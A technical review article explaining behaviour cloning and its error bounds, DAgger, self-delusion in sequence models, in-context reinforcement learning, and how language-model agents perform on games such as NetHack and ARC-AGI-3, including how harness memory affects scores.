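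People supplied much of the long-term plan, however. During the tests, the agent followed a fixed list of tasks, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. Without task labels, the clone that started from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% with them. Dreamer 4 also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for about 3% of its value. RL could therefore improve the agent's performance on each task but could hardly have planned the whole sequence.

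Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 beat OpenAI's clone with a hundredth of the data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of web video, but the clone trained on only 70,000 of them, which is about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. The agent OpenAI trained with RL in the real game found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, while Dreamer 4 found them in 0.7% of hour-long ones. However, OpenAI's agent needed 194,000 hours of practice in the game.

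The world model needed few action labels. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours, its predictions were 85% or 100% as good as with all the actions, depending on the measure of image quality. When they withheld all the actions from two regions of the game that look quite different from the rest, the model still got 76% to 80% of the benefit of having them. If this holds outside Minecraft, a network could learn a lot about how the world responds to actions from ordinary video, which almost never comes with a record of the actions.

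A person who tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model is an incomplete copy of the game. Items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason, and the model kept no information from more than 9.6 seconds earlier.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

The lack of demonstrations for recovering from a clone's own mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a clone differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, in situations that the expert reached. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of $T$ steps without one is $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this is

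$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To see how much the mistakes can cost, suppose that each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the clone is always in a situation that the expert would have reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. After that, the recordings may no longer be any guide. In the worst case the clone pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one, which makes $T - t + 1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

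$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the middle expression is about 5 for 100 steps and 20 for 200 steps, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. In ordinary supervised learning, such as labelling $T$ separate photographs, the expected number of mistakes is $\epsilon T$, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) established the quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

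Mistakes in Minecraft are usually less damaging than in the worst case. A slightly wrong camera movement does no lasting harm, which is why a clone trained from random weights could make a stone pickaxe in over half of its episodes, even though the task takes people nearly 2,800 actions. But an agent that falls into lava or drops its pickaxe can lose all its progress, and a longer task gives it more chances to make such a mistake.

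### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

More recordings of the same kind may not fix this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a car in a racing game from a person's laps. The program kept falling off the track, and extra laps didn't help, because the person drove much the same way every time and rarely had to recover from a mistake. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of getting unstuck from one. The program trained on them often got stuck against obstacles and stayed there.

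Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), asks the expert about the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Record the expert and clone a policy from the recordings.
2. Let this policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

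After 15 rounds of one lap each, the racing program no longer fell off the track. Mario also learned to get past the obstacles. The training is still entirely supervised, but the learner now helps determine which situations it trains on.

With enough rounds, DAgger replaces the quadratic bound with one close to $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner reaches and $u$ is the largest penalty a single mistake could lead to if the expert took over straight afterwards. If that penalty were never more than 5, an error rate of 0.1% would lead to a total penalty of at most about 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200. If a mistake can be fatal, $u$ may be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

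DAgger needs an expert to give the right action in thousands of odd situations that the learner reaches, and a collection of old videos can't supply those answers on request. RL also trains on situations that the learner reaches, but it needs only a reward. Dreamer 4 runs RL in situations generated by its world model, which may partly explain why it got further than the cloned policy it started from.

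### When cloning escapes the quadratic growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that theorists have been too pessimistic about cloning. The quadratic bound starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from a given number of recorded episodes, $n$, and ask how much reward a policy loses if it learned from them with the log-loss. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

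$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the average return, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the clone and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that training could have produced. The length of the episode doesn't appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 episodes, $\delta = 0.05$ and a single reward of 1 at the end, the loss is at most 0.014, whether the episode has 100 steps or 24,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length, but not to its square.

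The log-losses of the steps in an episode add up to the log-loss of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits entire episodes. Foster and colleagues use a standard result to show that the clone's episodes become statistically similar to the expert's as $n$ grows, whatever their length. This limits the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. That chance is the same whether the clone or the expert is acting, because they do the same thing until the first departure. An episode with a departure loses at most $R$, which gives the bound.

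The result has several conditions:

- Training must be able to produce the expert's policy exactly.
- The expert must always choose the same action in the same situation.
- One set of weights must serve for every step. With separate weights for each step, the quadratic growth returns when every step can earn a reward.

Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on the bound for every class of policies. Foster and colleagues cloned experts that had learned through RL in experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, and the clones didn't lose a larger share of the reward when episodes were longer.

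This is consistent with the racing results. Ross and colleagues trained simple linear controllers, which probably couldn't reproduce the expert's steering, and used losses other than log-loss. Transformers trained with log-loss come much closer to meeting the conditions.

But Minecraft recordings don't meet these conditions. Players in the same situation do different things, and OpenAI's labels were wrong for nearly one key press in ten. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary their actions, the number of episodes needed can still grow with the square of the episode length in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert. Players also know things that aren't on the screen, so a network that sees only the video may be unable to reproduce their choices at all.

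### Treating a guess as an expert's choice

A separate problem arises when the expert knows something that the recordings don't show, and it remains even if the network predicts the recordings perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model is trained only on which box the expert opened and what was inside, which was always the prize.

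The model now has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 50% and picks one at random. Its choice then becomes part of its input, and it predicts with certainty that the chosen box contains the prize. That prediction would be right if the expert had made the choice, but the real chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

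The effect can last over many steps. In another example, a player has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that has learned from the expert's records starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

Suppose the model happens to play machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best to 8%. But the model also treats its own choice as evidence for machine 3, because an expert would probably have chosen the best machine. It therefore puts the probability at 33%, higher than before it played. In one run of 20 rounds, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of them and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best.

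The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, meaning something imposed from outside that carries no information about what the expert knew. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result, the two calculations are

$$\text{expert's action:}\quad P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$\text{own action:}\quad P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

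The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$. A model that uses this formula learns only from the results of its actions. In all three runs with the slot machines, this model tried several machines and then settled on the best one. The model using the first formula did so in only one of three runs.

To train a network to behave this way, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own actions and have an informed expert reveal the right action afterwards. This resembles DAgger but is done for a different reason. DAgger would be of little use to a clone that predicted the expert perfectly, but self-delusion would remain even if the network predicted the records perfectly. They describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem. If the network opens box 2 during training but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording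 can't show what would have happened after opening box 2.

The problem is small when observations soon reveal what the expert knew. It also arises when a model is conditioned on a goal or a score. Asking a Decision Transformer for a return of 100 amounts to assuming that the gamble will succeed, which the model cannot predict.

In Minecraft, a player may dig in a spot because they saw a cave there a minute earlier. An agent trained to imitate players could dig at random and then act as if there were a cave below. RL in the real game corrects this, because the agent digs without knowing what the player knew and finds out what is there. Dreamer 4's agent practises in a model that learned from recordings of people playing, so the model could be too optimistic about what the agent will find. As precautions, Hafner and colleagues kept the current task out of the information used to predict the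 next frame, and trained those predictions on ordinary play instead of selected successes. But if the player saw the cave more than 9.6 seconds before digging, that sighting is missing from the model's input, and the model may learn that caves tend to appear where people dig.

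## Learning a new task from the context alone

The model at the slot machines had to learn from its own wins and losses with no change to its weights. GPT-3 had made learning without weight changes look possible, because it could often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its input. Those examples included the right answers, however. In trial and error, a model has to choose an action, see the reward, and use it to choose better next time. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for agents that solve new tasks this way, from the history in their input and without updating their parameters.

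### Data that make it worth looking back

GPT-3 can learn from examples in its input, though nobody designed it to. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether this ability comes from the training data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight pictures with their labels, then a ninth picture whose label it had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could succeed by memorising labels and ignoring the examples.

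Some of the sequences were "bursty", meaning the character in the ninth picture had already appeared three times among the eight examples. In these sequences, the network could also find a matching picture and copy its label. A second character appeared three times too, so copying the most common label wouldn't work. Text is similarly bursty, since a rare name that has just come up in a document is likely to come up again soon.

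To see which method a network had learned, Chan and colleagues showed it two characters it had never seen, with labels assigned at random for that sequence, so only the examples could help. Networks learned to use the examples only when the training data had both bursts and a large number of rare characters. With 90% bursty sequences, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved learning from the examples and weakened memorisation. It also helped to give each character several possible labels but keep its label the same within a sequence. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned to use the examples when trained on the same data.

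At first the networks could do one thing or the other, and some lost the ability to use examples as training went on. They managed both when the characters followed Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common item has a probability

$$p(k) \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for many languages, the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. At this value, the networks memorised the common characters and used the examples in the context for new ones.

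This experiment illustrates the data-distribution objection and makes it more precise. The training data contained no record of anyone labelling the new characters, so the network wasn't repeating recorded behaviour. It had learned to look back for a match because the data made doing so useful for prediction. If this holds more generally, a network should learn from rewards in its input when it needs them to predict the next action.

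### Imitating an agent while it learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, created such data from the training runs of RL agents. An agent looking for an invisible goal wanders at first, then reaches it by accident, and many episodes later walks straight to it. To predict the agent's next action from several earlier episodes, a network has to estimate how good the agent has become and how it will improve next. The data used to train Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer either showed little improvement or was split into pieces too short to show it. Laskin and colleagues think this is why neither network could improve at a new task by trial and error within its input.

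In Algorithm Distillation, RL agents first learn many tasks separately, and a program saves everything each agent did from start to finish. A transformer then learns to predict the actions:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $n$ indexes the training runs, $o_t$ is what the agent sees, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, including rewards and earlier episodes. This is behaviour cloning with a learner as the demonstrator, and it uses no return labels. In a new task, the transformer's input starts empty and fills with its own actions and their rewards.

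| Task | What the agent has to find out | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | The position of an invisible goal on a 9 by 9 grid | 20 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | The positions of an invisible key and an invisible door | 50 |
| Watermaze | The position of a hidden platform in a 3D arena, from camera images | 50 |

The transformer improved from one episode to the next on all three, and on a larger grid that gave only a single reward per episode. On the grids, its final performance matched that of RL² trained for a billion steps. RL² is a method that uses RL to train a network to adapt quickly. In Watermaze, the transformer came within 13% of RL². It scored close to the maximum on Key-to-Door, although its training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of positions. A transformer trained only on expert episodes did not improve between episodes on most of the tasks.

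The transformer also needed less experience than the agents it had imitated. Those agents pooled the experience of many copies playing at once, while the transformer learned from the history of each copy separately. Laskin and colleagues also sped it up by keeping only every tenth episode of a training run. The recorded agent then seemed to improve ten times as fast, and the transformer learned to improve faster than the original. The original agents still reached slightly higher final scores.

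### How much there was to learn

Sceptics objected that each new task required the transformer to learn very little. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, and specifying one of 81 squares takes

$$\log_2 81 \approx 6.3 \text{ bits}$$

One successful episode reveals everything the agent needs to know about the task, so a simple rule would be enough. If the input contains a reward, the agent returns to where it came from, and otherwise it explores as a beginner would. An agent that followed this rule would appear to be running an RL algorithm, but the rule would not help with a different kind of task.

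Some of the results fit this explanation well. The transformer needed only two to four episodes in its input to learn a grid task almost perfectly, which is about as many as it takes for the input to include a recent success. The failure of the expert-only version also fits, because experts nearly always reach the goal, so their recordings don't show what to do when no reward has come.

The best evidence for something more general comes from a bandit problem, which involves repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. This one had ten options and 100 choices. The transformer learned from demonstrations by the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to each option's average payoff so far, larger for options it has seldom tried, and picks the highest total. In training, the odd-numbered options were the better ones 95% of the time, and in the test the even-numbered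 ones were. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed problem, and RL² did worse. The transformer had evidently learned to respond to the payoffs and not just to prefer odd numbers.

Laskin and colleagues trained and tested within one family of tasks at a time, so the test still involved the same kind of problem as the training. Sceptics wanted to see a network that had learned from Dark Room go on to learn a game with keys and locked boxes. Wider families would need many more training runs, and *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) already describes the effort of collecting them as an obstacle.

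### Predicting the best action from the evidence

A network can learn to explore without seeing anyone improve. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained what they call a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Its input is a set of interactions with some task, which may be random, and a state $s$. It learns to predict the best action $a^*$ for that task:

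$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j)\right]$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network's probability for the action and $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions. The researchers can supply $a^*$ because they set up the training tasks and know the answers.

Although this loss has no term for exploration, on bandit problems with five options DPT explored as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, two algorithms designed to explore. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, picks a guess about the task at random, weighted by how probable each guess is given the evidence, and acts as if that guess were true.

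The five slot machines from the previous section show why prediction leads to the same behaviour. With no evidence, each machine is equally likely to be the best, so a network that samples from its predictions tries them all equally often. After a loss on machine 3, the correct prediction gives that machine only an 8% chance of being the best, so the network mostly tries the others, and it settles on one machine as evidence builds up.

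DPT also avoids the self-delusion of the model that treated its own choices as an expert's. The probability of a task $\tau$ given the interactions is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\prod_j P(a_j \mid D_{j-1})\,P(r_j \mid \tau, a_j)$$

The first factor in the product is the chance of each recorded action. If whoever collected the data knew no more than the earlier results, that factor is the same for every task and cancels out. Only the payoffs $r_j$ count as evidence. Lee and colleagues make this a condition of their proof that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, along with a network that fits its training data perfectly. (For tasks with several steps, the proof covers a slightly modified version of DPT.)

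DPT can outperform the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, the options shared hidden features, so the payoff from one gave information about the others. Thompson sampling collected the interactions without using this structure, but DPT learned to use it and did almost as well as an algorithm given the features in advance. In a version of Dark Room with goals DPT had never seen, Lee and colleagues gave it random interactions with an average return of 1.1, and it achieved a return of 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with random data because it is trained to improve somewhat on the behavior in its input, rather than to act optimally at once.

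These gains over the data come partly from the labels, since every training task had to be solved first to produce them. When Lee and colleagues replaced the perfect labels with actions from agents trained by RL, DPT did about as well, but those agents had learned the answers from reward. Their guarantee also weakens as the test tasks become more frequent in testing than they were in training, and it does not cover tasks that could never have appeared in training.

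### Language models and unknown payoffs

A general language model has no such training tasks. Its training text describes bandit algorithms but probably includes very few complete logs of someone trying options and narrowing them down. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button altogether after the early rounds in more than 60% of its 500-round runs.

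A greedy player, who tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average, can fail in the same way. The best button pays nothing on the first try with probability 0.4. The chance that at least one of the others pays is $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$. When both happen, the best button's average is stuck at zero while the other's can never fall that low, so the player never goes back. The probability is

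$$0.4 \times 0.87 \approx 0.35$$

The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, instructions to reason first, and a table of each button's average payoff in place of the list of rounds. Without the table, it failed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a program can easily compute such a table for five buttons, but that it may be unclear what to summarise in a complicated task.

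These models date from 2023. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) examines how newer but fairly small models fail, mainly Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the larger two tried 65%, with hardly any new ones after the first ten rounds. When they had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried only 25%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its input, even if that button gave low rewards. This tendency makes sense for predicting text, where recent words often recur. The largest model had mostly lost it but was still greedy.

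The largest model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases the model pressed the button with the best record so far instead of the one its reasoning supported. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. They then trained the models with RL on reasoning the models had written themselves, with the payoffs as the reward. The models explored more and acted on correct reasoning more often, though their exploration still fell short of optimal. Allowing longer reasoning and training on expert examples also helped. The models had at most 256 tokens per turn in the standard setting, so the results may not generalize well to recent models that reason at much greater length.

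What the reward is for also matters. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studies agents that learn from any feedback in their input, such as rewards, search results or error messages. In its test task, the agent has to identify a hidden target. It can use tools that give uncertain evidence, each at a cost, and it chooses when to answer. A correct answer scores $\delta^{C}$, where $C$ is the total cost of the tools used and $\delta$ is below 1, and a wrong answer scores nothing.

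Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its answer, and using a tool would raise its expected accuracy to 75% but multiply its score by $\delta = 0.9$. It should answer now, because that scores 0.70 on average, while using the tool scores $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$. Rewarding every useful piece of evidence along the way would teach it to use the tool. Wu and colleagues prove that rewards for individual steps are safe only if, at every point, every action that is best by those rewards is also best for the final score. In their experiments, transformers learned different decision rules from different rewards, and a pretrained language model showed the same effect when they reworded the text. With supervised training, the transformers could also learn to carry out three given learning algorithms. Training therefore shaped both whether and how a network learned from its context.

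### Can a fixed network imitate years of learning?

Everything an agent needs to learn about five buttons or a dark room fits easily in its input. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which could mean learning far more than these tasks require. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a network can't get this ability by imitating something that has it.

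Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q-network, the kind of RL agent behind the Atari recordings, learn the game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. The transformer's weights are then fixed and it plays on by itself. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another ten million moves until it played better than anything it had watched, as the Q-network might. The Q-network improves through millions of weight changes, each building on the ones before. The transformer would have to reproduce their combined effect in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its input. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would find the Q-network's training program and run it, but a real transformer can only approximate this as closely as its own fixed computation allows.

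Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few weight updates within its input, so the disagreement is about how many. One commenter on the essay said that a transformer with $D$ layers can carry out at most about $D$ updates in sequence while processing its input, however long that input is. The theory from Wu and colleagues fits this limit in one respect, because the depth of the transformer they construct can grow in proportion to the number of turns. But their result shows only that this depth is sufficient, and a shallower network might manage with a different method.

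The most persistent reply in the comments was that a language model can write notes. Each token it writes carries the last layer's result back to the first, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. Byrnes answered that notes are just more text to read. A student who spends weeks on linear algebra changes as she reads, so a sentence about eigenvectors eventually makes sense to her, but the model reads every sentence, including its own notes, with the same weights and must understand it within a limited number of layers. His opponent thought RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to try another when one fails. Neither side had an experiment to settle this.

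Other commenters blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A recurrent network carries a state forward from step to step, and a large enough state could in principle hold all the weights of another network. Byrnes agrees but thinks training would never find such a solution. One commenter reported that a small recurrent network trained to imitate UCB for 50 steps went on learning until step 100. UCB is an easy case, though, because for ten options it only has to keep a count and an average for each, or 20 numbers, while the Q-network's learning is spread over all its weights.

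Developers could also keep training a language model on what it has worked out in its context. Byrnes treats this as a separate question, because the learning would come from the added training program, not from imitation. He is also pessimistic about this approach, and predicts in the comments that a closed system of language models couldn't come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights, though he doesn't give his reasons there.

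Algorithm Distillation is the obvious candidate for a counterexample, since its transformer learned to improve by imitating agents that were improving. Byrnes hesitates to take it at face value, and the published results give him some support. In the Dark Room tests, the transformer played 1,000 episodes (20,000 steps), but it could learn the task with only two to four episodes (at most 80 steps) in its input. It was reusing a recent discovery rather than building on a thousand episodes of experience. The transformer's speed doesn't settle whether it learned how to learn, either. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent may need only two, because they have learned how to beat that opponent rather than how to learn.

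Byrnes suggests a better test, which is to stop recording the teacher well before it has finished learning and see whether the student improves beyond anything in the recordings. A commenter offered a later experiment like Algorithm Distillation as an example, but then agreed that its graph didn't show the student beating the best play it had seen. DPT did beat the algorithm that collected its data, but its training labels gave it the right answers.

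The experiments therefore suggest that a model can learn by trial and error from context when the unknown part of a task is small and training covered similar tasks. They don't show the open-ended learning Byrnes has in mind, and his argument that transformers can't do this from context depends on a judgement about what they can practically compute. Many agentic tasks may need only the more limited kind of learning. An agent fixing a program has to find out which file contains the error, and one playing the unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has to work out their rules as it plays.

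## Language models as agents in games and long tasks

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called a harness, to play a game. The harness puts a description of the situation into the model's input. The model writes some reasoning and then an action. The harness carries out the action and adds a description of the result to the input for the next turn.

Suppose the task is to find a coin in a house. The harness reports that the agent is in a kitchen with doors to the north and east. The model writes that it came in from the north and hasn't tried the east door, then gives the action "go east". The harness reports a pantry with a coin on the shelf, and the model writes "take coin". If $h_t$ is the history so far, $z_t$ the reasoning, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ the next observation, one turn is

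$$z_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The reasoning has no effect on the house, but it changes which action the model is likely to take, because the model predicts the action from text that now includes the reasoning.

A chatbot can run this loop with no training as an agent. ReAct, an early example, prompted a model to alternate between thoughts and actions. Sang and colleagues call such systems "pipeline-based" because a program outside the model organises the work. In newer systems, which they call "model-native", the model learns during training when to plan, use a tool or save a note.

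### Knowing a game and playing it

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games that RL researchers already used. The games generate new levels each time, so a model can't rely on a memorised solution. Each model received the rules, a list of possible actions and text descriptions of the last 16 observations, and had to name its next action. Most of the models were chat assistants fine-tuned to follow instructions.

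GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, did well only on the simplest game. The scores for the first four games come from The Decoder.

| Game | Typical number of turns | Time people need to master it | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, finding and moving objects on a grid | 10 | Seconds | 78% |
| TextWorld, exploring a house described in words | 100 | Minutes | Just over 40% |
| Baba Is AI, puzzles in which the player changes the rules | 100 | Hours | 34% |
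| Crafter, a simplified Minecraft | 1,000 | Hours | 33% |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years | Under 1% |

The sixth game, MiniHack, includes quests and box-pushing puzzles that no model solved. Across all six games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6% and GPT-4o averaged 32.3%. Adding a picture of the game to the text lowered GPT-4o's average to 22.6% but slightly raised Claude's.

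In NetHack, the models often died from eating rotten food, or left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game. When Paglieri and colleagues asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly described them as dangerous. The same gap between knowing and doing appeared in the slot-machine tests. The data-distribution objection could explain this gap, because the web has plenty of advice about NetHack but probably far fewer records that pair each situation with the key a good player pressed.

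The set-up may also have held the models back. In TextWorld they kept returning to rooms they had already searched, possibly because their input only included the last 16 observations.

The best NetHack score, 1.57%, came from o1-preview, the RL-trained model from the cipher tests. That was almost three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but still close to zero.

NetHack was still hard for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 made 1.78% progress when it chose every basic action itself. With larger actions carried out by code, it made 4.64% progress and reached the sixth level of the dungeon on average, instead of the first or second. Each game also cost about $6 instead of $50. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

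### Learning from rewards in the prompt

NetHack appears in a great deal of text, whereas Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) tested GPT-4o in *PARL* on tasks in which the situation is just a few numbers. They left the model's weights unchanged and added every state, action and reward from 100 episodes to its prompt. They compared GPT-4o with PPO and two other RL methods, which trained small networks from scratch on up to a thousand times as many episodes.

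In Frozen Lake, the player has to cross a small grid without falling into a hole. GPT-4o reached the goal in 66% of test episodes, about as often as PPO (67%). It never reached the goal without the history, or when the researchers replaced the rewards in the history with random ones. GPT-4o therefore needed the real rewards, which is good evidence that it learned by trial and error. But there was little to learn, and once GPT-4o had found a route, it kept using that route without looking for a better one.

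In blackjack, GPT-4o won an average of 0.20 per hand and PPO won 0.04, but the difference could easily be chance. Results vary so much from hand to hand that each average has a standard error of about 0.09. Even perfect play usually loses slightly to the dealer, so luck must account for much of GPT-4o's average.

In Taxi, the agent has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The environment packs the whole situation into one number:

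$$s = \big((\text{row} \times 5 + \text{column}) \times 5 + \text{passenger}\big) \times 4 + \text{destination}$$

In Taxi, for example, the state number 6 means that the taxi is in the top left corner, the passenger is at stop 1 and the destination is stop 2. In Frozen Lake, it refers to a square on the grid. GPT-4o learned more slowly when it had to decode these numbers itself, so a script translated them into sentences for the main comparison.

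GPT-4o failed at Taxi even with the translation. Its average return was −697 over 100 steps, where an ordinary step scores −1 and an illegal pick-up or drop-off scores −10. Well over half of its actions must have been illegal, which is worse than choosing among the six actions at random. The RL agents didn't deliver the passenger either, but they learned to avoid illegal actions and scored −100. GPT-4o did better with no history of earlier episodes (−569), so the long history seems to have hurt its performance.

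### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. People with no preparation had solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The score rewards efficient learning as well as success. For each level that the agent completes, it is

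$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs 100 actions to complete a level with a human baseline of 10 scores 1% on that level, and later levels count for more. At launch, the baseline for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%, about what someone would get by completing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline.

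| Model | When scored | Score on ARC Prize's general harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% |

(The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from ARC Prize's April revision of its paper. In the original version, the best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.) The next models hardly improved on these results. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize reports the July record in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September record in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

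ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each new game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. This bears on the dispute in the previous section over whether a model with fixed weights can get further by writing notes. Astra's notes evidently helped it learn the rules of a small game, but this is a much smaller task than the weeks of study Byrnes had in mind.

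### What the harness remembers

With another harness, Astra scored 99.9%. The two harnesses differ in what information they retain for the model, and the effect of memory was already clear in July. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

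OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarises old material instead of losing it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the lower score had greatly understated the model's ability.

By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Astra's scores depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

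| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many reports compare the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage also made this comparison, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. The 99.9% therefore can't be treated as a further gain on the 62.7% or ranked with Opus 5's 30.16%.

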